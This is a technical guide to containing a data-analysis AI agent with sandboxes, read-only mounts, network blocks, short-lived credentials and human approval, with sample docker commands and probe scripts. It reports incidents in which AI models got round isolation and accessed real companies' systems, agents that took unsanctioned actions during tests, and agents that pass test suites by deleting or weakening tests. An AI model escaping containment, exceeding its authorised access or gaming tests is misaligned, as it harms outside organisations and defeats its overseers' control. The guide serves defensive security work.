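Simple validation works well in Biotrackr because its agent never writes code. All 12 of the agent's tools only read data, and the tools that take a date reject anything else, including a fragment of SQL. Users can delete a conversation through the website, but the agent has no tool for it. A data-analysis agent has to run Python that nobody has seen before. No check as simple as date validation can tell a good script from a bad one, so the agent's safety depends much more on where the script runs.

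### Isolation from the host machine

A Linux program relies on requests to the kernel, called system calls, for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file or starting another program. The main forms of isolation differ in which software handles these calls.

| Isolation | How it works | What an escape requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The program runs under an account with few rights, and a filter refuses some system calls | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | A strict filter can break legitimate programs |
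| Container | The kernel also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Little, but the host's kernel stays exposed |
| User-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, answers most system calls | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the host | Slower file and network operations, and some programs fail |
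| Small virtual machine, such as Amazon's Firecracker | The program gets its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features separate from the host | A flaw in Firecracker, the host's virtualisation software or the processor | More memory per run, and a host that supports virtual machines |

For the shop, gVisor is a reasonable choice because an analysis script spends most of its time calculating. A service that runs code from many strangers on the same machine has more reason to use virtual machines.

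Up to version 1.0.18, Langflow ran users' components on the local machine with no sandbox to isolate them. A November 2024 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* classes this as remote code execution.

Even a sandbox suggested in OWASP's guideline can fail to isolate code. One that it suggests, mcp-run-python, runs Python inside a JavaScript program and offers this to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25905 Lack of isolation in mcp-run-python leads to MCP server takeover* reports that a script could change the JavaScript around it, so an attacker might take over the server and replace the agent's tools.

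Even perfect isolation protects only what is outside. A script can misuse any data, password or connection that the shop puts inside.

### Files, network access and credentials

A read-only mount lets the sandbox read a folder but not change it. It would have saved the shop's invoices, because the kernel would have blocked the deletion. A script can still copy everything it reads into its output, so the shop should also keep any data the task doesn't need out of the folder.

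Files that give coding agents standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md`, need the same protection. Agents read them at the start of a session, and OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that anyone who changes one, including the agent itself, can steer every later session. Using a fresh container for each run does little to prevent this if the agent then loads a file that an attacker has already changed.

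An outbound-network allowlist specifies which addresses the sandbox may contact, and a firewall or proxy outside the sandbox blocks all others. This limits data theft and downloads of malicious code, but an approved address may also accept data from strangers. If the shop allows a public code-hosting site so the agent can download examples, an injected script may be able to upload the customer list to an attacker's account there. Blocking all network access is safer when the task allows it, and OWASP recommends doing so. Velida, who follows most of the guidelines closely, lists tighter outbound access among the improvements Biotrackr still needs.

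Short-lived, narrow credentials limit what an agent can do and for how long. Instead of giving the agent the database's main password, the shop could issue a token that can only read one sales table and expires after 15 minutes. If a script leaks the token, whoever holds it can read the whole table until it expires. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommended this approach. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes their advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

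The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity. If the shop's agent uses the manager's account, the log will show a deletion by the manager, and the shop may take longer to notice that the agent did it. A separate identity also gives the shop a way to stop the agent. Biotrackr's developer can disable the agent's identity without shutting down the rest of the application. The agent then gets no new tokens, but those it already holds may work until they expire, which is another reason to make tokens short-lived.

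Many companies may lack such a switch. In survey figures from the security vendor Kiteworks, quoted by Zuplo, 60 percent of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 55 percent couldn't isolate AI systems from the wider network. Both companies sell products in this area, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Packages, resource limits and scanning

A package allowlist permits only software that the team has approved, which stops an agent from installing malware under an invented name. It works best when the sandbox can reach only the team's own package store, because the agent could otherwise download the same code from another site. OWASP also suggests blocking packages below a minimum age and being suspicious of any that are less than 30 days old or have very few downloads. An age limit gives others time to report malware before the agent can install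 it, but it also delays urgent security fixes. An approved version can still turn out to have a flaw, so the team has to keep auditing the versions on its allowlist.

For a data-analysis agent, it is easier to build a container image that already includes the usual analysis packages and block the agent from installing anything else. The agent then has to request any other package it needs.

Resource limits cap memory, processor time, disk space and the number of processes. Biotrackr runs its agent on a quarter of a processor with 512 MB of memory. Such limits stop a runaway script from taking down the machine, but they reset with each new run. In the earlier example, where nested retries produced 125 calls to a payment service, each run could have stayed within its limits. The shop also needs a cap on the whole task, such as 20 runs and a fixed budget for model calls.

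Scanning code before it runs can block a script that contains a known dangerous pattern. But CodeShield's scanner missed about a fifth of the insecure code in its makers' own test, and a scanner has no flaw to find in a well-written script that deletes the wrong folder. A scan is worth adding because it is quick, but the other limits should be strict enough that a miss does little damage.

### Can a person approve each run?

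Human approval can catch a mistake that no fixed rule covers, such as the deletion of genuine repeat orders. But the person may not pay attention or understand the code. OWASP reports that many developers run coding agents with auto-accept on, so the agent acts without waiting for approval. Its agentic list also includes misplaced trust (ASI09), which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises as attackers exploiting people's overtrust in an agent's output to obtain unsafe approvals. Neither document measures how often people approve something harmful.

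The workload alone makes careless approval likely. If the shop's agent asks for approval 100 times a day, a manager who spends two minutes on each request needs 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, while one who spends five seconds needs about 8 minutes. Most managers would soon drift towards five-second reviews. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the agent will make 25 harmful requests in a year of 250 working days, and even a manager who catches 80 percent of them will approve five.

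More time doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The two experienced engineers in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* disagreed on 17 of 50 samples. One of them must have been wrong on each of those 17, so their average accuracy was at most 83 percent. They also knew they were looking for security problems, whereas a manager who approves a sales script is mainly interested in the sales.

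Reviewers can also concentrate on the change they requested and miss edits to other files. OWASP calls this "review anchoring" and describes it as the most common review failure in agentic coding, but gives no figures. An automatic list of every changed file would help, especially if it highlighted changes to tests, build scripts and the agent's standing instructions.

Approval is more useful when requests are rare and show what the action would do. If the sandbox makes most runs harmless, the shop can let them proceed and ask the manager only about changes to live data. Two such requests a day would take four minutes. The agent can first run its script on a copy of the data, and ordinary software can then compare the copy with the original. The manager would see a summary such as "Delete 4,200 invoices, including 4,150 from this year", which is much easier to judge than a line of Python.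 The shop's software should record which script the manager approved and block any other version.

User approval also needs to come before the code runs. In IBM's version of Langflow, an assistant wrote components in Python and asked the user to approve them. An August 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.3, which ran the model's code on the server to validate it before the user had approved anything. A script could therefore have sent data out while the user was still reading the code.

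### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to give all agents a common place for such checks. Version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced on 2 September that its developers had donated the standard to OWASP's generative AI project. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the aim as controls that companies can move from one agent framework to another.

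The standard works through hooks, which are points where the software that runs the agent must pause and request a decision. When the shop's agent tries to run a shell command, the software sends the command, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. The Agent Control Standard launch announcement lists three possible answers: allow, deny or modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds asking about the action and deferring it. Hooks fire, too, when an agent stores a memory or starts another agent. The standard also covers a common log format and a live inventory of the agent's models and tools.

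This is a control outside the model as long as the software fires the hook every time and follows the answer. The Guardian Agent also needs a good rule. It can easily refuse all calls to an email tool, but a request to run a Python script contains only the script's text, so the Guardian Agent has to predict the script's effects, as any scanner does. A sandbox doesn't need that prediction, so ACS can't replace one.

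The standard is also young. At launch, its work on agent identity and its extension for coding agents, which would cover file edits and command execution, were still in progress. The roadmap in a copy of the project's code, *Agent Control Standard*, lists version 0.1 as a public preview. A sample Guardian Agent is planned for version 1, and a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" for version 3. That copy may be out of date, because the launch announcement mentions reference implementations. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor, and Zenity co-founder Bargury co-created the standard. Neither launch account includes a test of how many harmful actions the standard stops.

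ACS could be confused with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials and is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's specification also defines where an agent must stop for a policy decision, and it leaves enforcement to the host software. Forkast reports that OWASP, NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are writing rules for agents without formal coordination. The shop could reasonably use ACS hooks if its agent framework already supports them, but it has little reason to delay deployment until the standard is finished.

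### Why isolation needs testing

Three cases from 2026 show that a team can believe its agents are contained when they aren't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (Bhushan, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, 2026).

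These cases call for different tests. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic attributed its models' internet access to a configuration error. Trying to connect from inside the environment might have exposed it. OpenAI's environment could have passed the same test, because the controls existed and the models found ways round them. Finding such weaknesses requires people or models to attack the sandbox. In the British case, the sandbox worked as designed. Bhushan's explanation is that the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise, so the institute would have needed to compare their permissions with the task.

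All three involved cybersecurity tests, in which the agents had reason to look for weaknesses, so the 10 runs out of 122 are a poor guide to how often a sales-analysis agent would misbehave. They do show that a network diagram or a setting in a file is weak evidence of isolation.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but the company found it only when it reviewed its transcripts in July. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it detected possible internet access, one day before it had identified all three incidents.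 Possible internet access is a good stop condition because it doesn't require proof of harm.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's planned improvements under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Only the alignment improvements are meant to change how the model behaves.

### A data-analysis agent in Germany

Suppose the shop must keep its data in Germany, where Microsoft's code-vulnerability evaluator isn't available. The shop wants an agent that answers managers' questions about sales by writing and running Python and shell commands. It uses each script once and then deletes it.

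Each night, ordinary software exports the orders without names, addresses or customer comments. The agent's own software runs outside the sandbox, because it has to reach the model, and sends each script to a new container:

```sh
docker run --rm --runtime runsc --user 1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=200m \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/exports/orders,dst=/data,readonly \
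  --mount type=bind,src=/work/run42,dst=/out \
  shop-analysis timeout -s KILL 600 python /out/report.py
```

The first line selects gVisor, whose program is called `runsc`, and removes administrator rights. The second cuts off the network and makes the container's own files read-only, apart from a small temporary folder. The third limits memory, processor use and the number of processes. The script can read the orders in `/data` and write only its report to `/out`, and it has ten minutes to finish. Shell commands go through the same container. Nothing here limits how much the script writes to `/out`, so the shop needs a disk quota on that folder.

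The shop then has to show that these settings work. It can run a few probes inside the container every time it changes the set-up:

```sh
test "$(id -u)" -ne 0 || echo "FAIL: runs as root"
touch /data/probe && echo "FAIL: can change the orders"
curl -m 5 https://test.example.com && echo "FAIL: can reach the network"
```

The last probe can make an open sandbox look closed, because the connection also fails if the image doesn't include `curl` or the test server is down. The shop should first run the probe with the network on and confirm that it connects.

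The table sets out the full case. Each stop condition applies before launch and afterwards.

| Risk | Control | Proof that it operates | What remains | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | No comments in the export, no network | A planted instruction in a product name tells the agent to contact a test server, which receives nothing | A misleading report | The test server receives a request |
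| Tools that execute the model's text | Only the sandbox runs code; other tools accept fixed formats | Tools reject SQL fragments and paths that contain `..` | Inputs that nobody tested | Any tool outside the sandbox runs the model's text |
| Harmful commands | Read-only copy of the data, new container for each run | A script tries to delete the orders and fails | Wrong figures in a report | A script changes the export or live data |
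| Malicious packages | Approved packages in the image, no installation | An attempt to install another package fails | A flaw in an approved package | An installation succeeds |
| Chains of permitted tools | No email or upload tool; a manager sends the report | The agent's tool list matches the approved one | A manager forwards sensitive figures | An unapproved tool appears |
| Escape from the sandbox | gVisor, no root account, no passwords on the host | The probes pass, and a specialist fails to break out | An unknown flaw in gVisor or the host | A script reads a marker file on the host, or a critical security fix is overdue |
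| Resource exhaustion | Limits on each run and each task | An endless loop and a memory-hungry script both stop at their limits | A wasted daily budget | A test run exceeds its limit |

One person should be responsible for stopping the agent and should be able to disable its identity without asking permission. The shop should also start with a routine task, such as monthly totals. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports that the six cyber agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

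If all the tests pass, the missing evaluator isn't a good reason to keep this agent out of use. The shop still won't know the defect rate, but that rate has little bearing on the harm these scripts can do, because they don't take input from visitors or stay in service. Wrong figures are probably the larger danger, and neither the evaluator nor the sandbox checks for those.

### If the code also goes to customers

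The answer changes if the shop sells the agent's scripts to other retailers, who will run them on their own machines, perhaps as administrators and with a connection to their live databases. The German sandbox's limits won't apply there, so the shop has to find flaws before release. The missing measurement is then a reason to stop until the shop has a substitute for it.

In the labelled sample from the earlier example, experts found flaws in 4 percent of the scripts that both the scanner and the model judge had passed. If the shop sells 30 such scripts and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one script is flawed is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71 percent. An overall rate is therefore not enough to justify releasing a particular script. If an expert then reviews all 30 and catches 80 percent of the remaining flaws, and the shop repairs them, the chance that at least one flawed script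 reaches customers falls to 1 − 0.992³⁰, or about 21 percent.

Exploit tests should lower the risk further, especially for scripts that take text from the public. The agent shouldn't write all of these tests. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a failing test suite to pass by deleting tests, weakening them or writing ones that accept the faulty behaviour. It recommends that people write the tests for logins, permissions, input validation and cryptography, and that each change have a human owner who has approved it.

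The shop should hold back a release if a test confirms an exploitable flaw, if someone has removed a security test without a good reason, or if the script is in a language that neither the detectors nor the reviewers can read. It also needs a way to send customers a fix, because deleting its own copy of a faulty script doesn't remove the copies customers have already installed.
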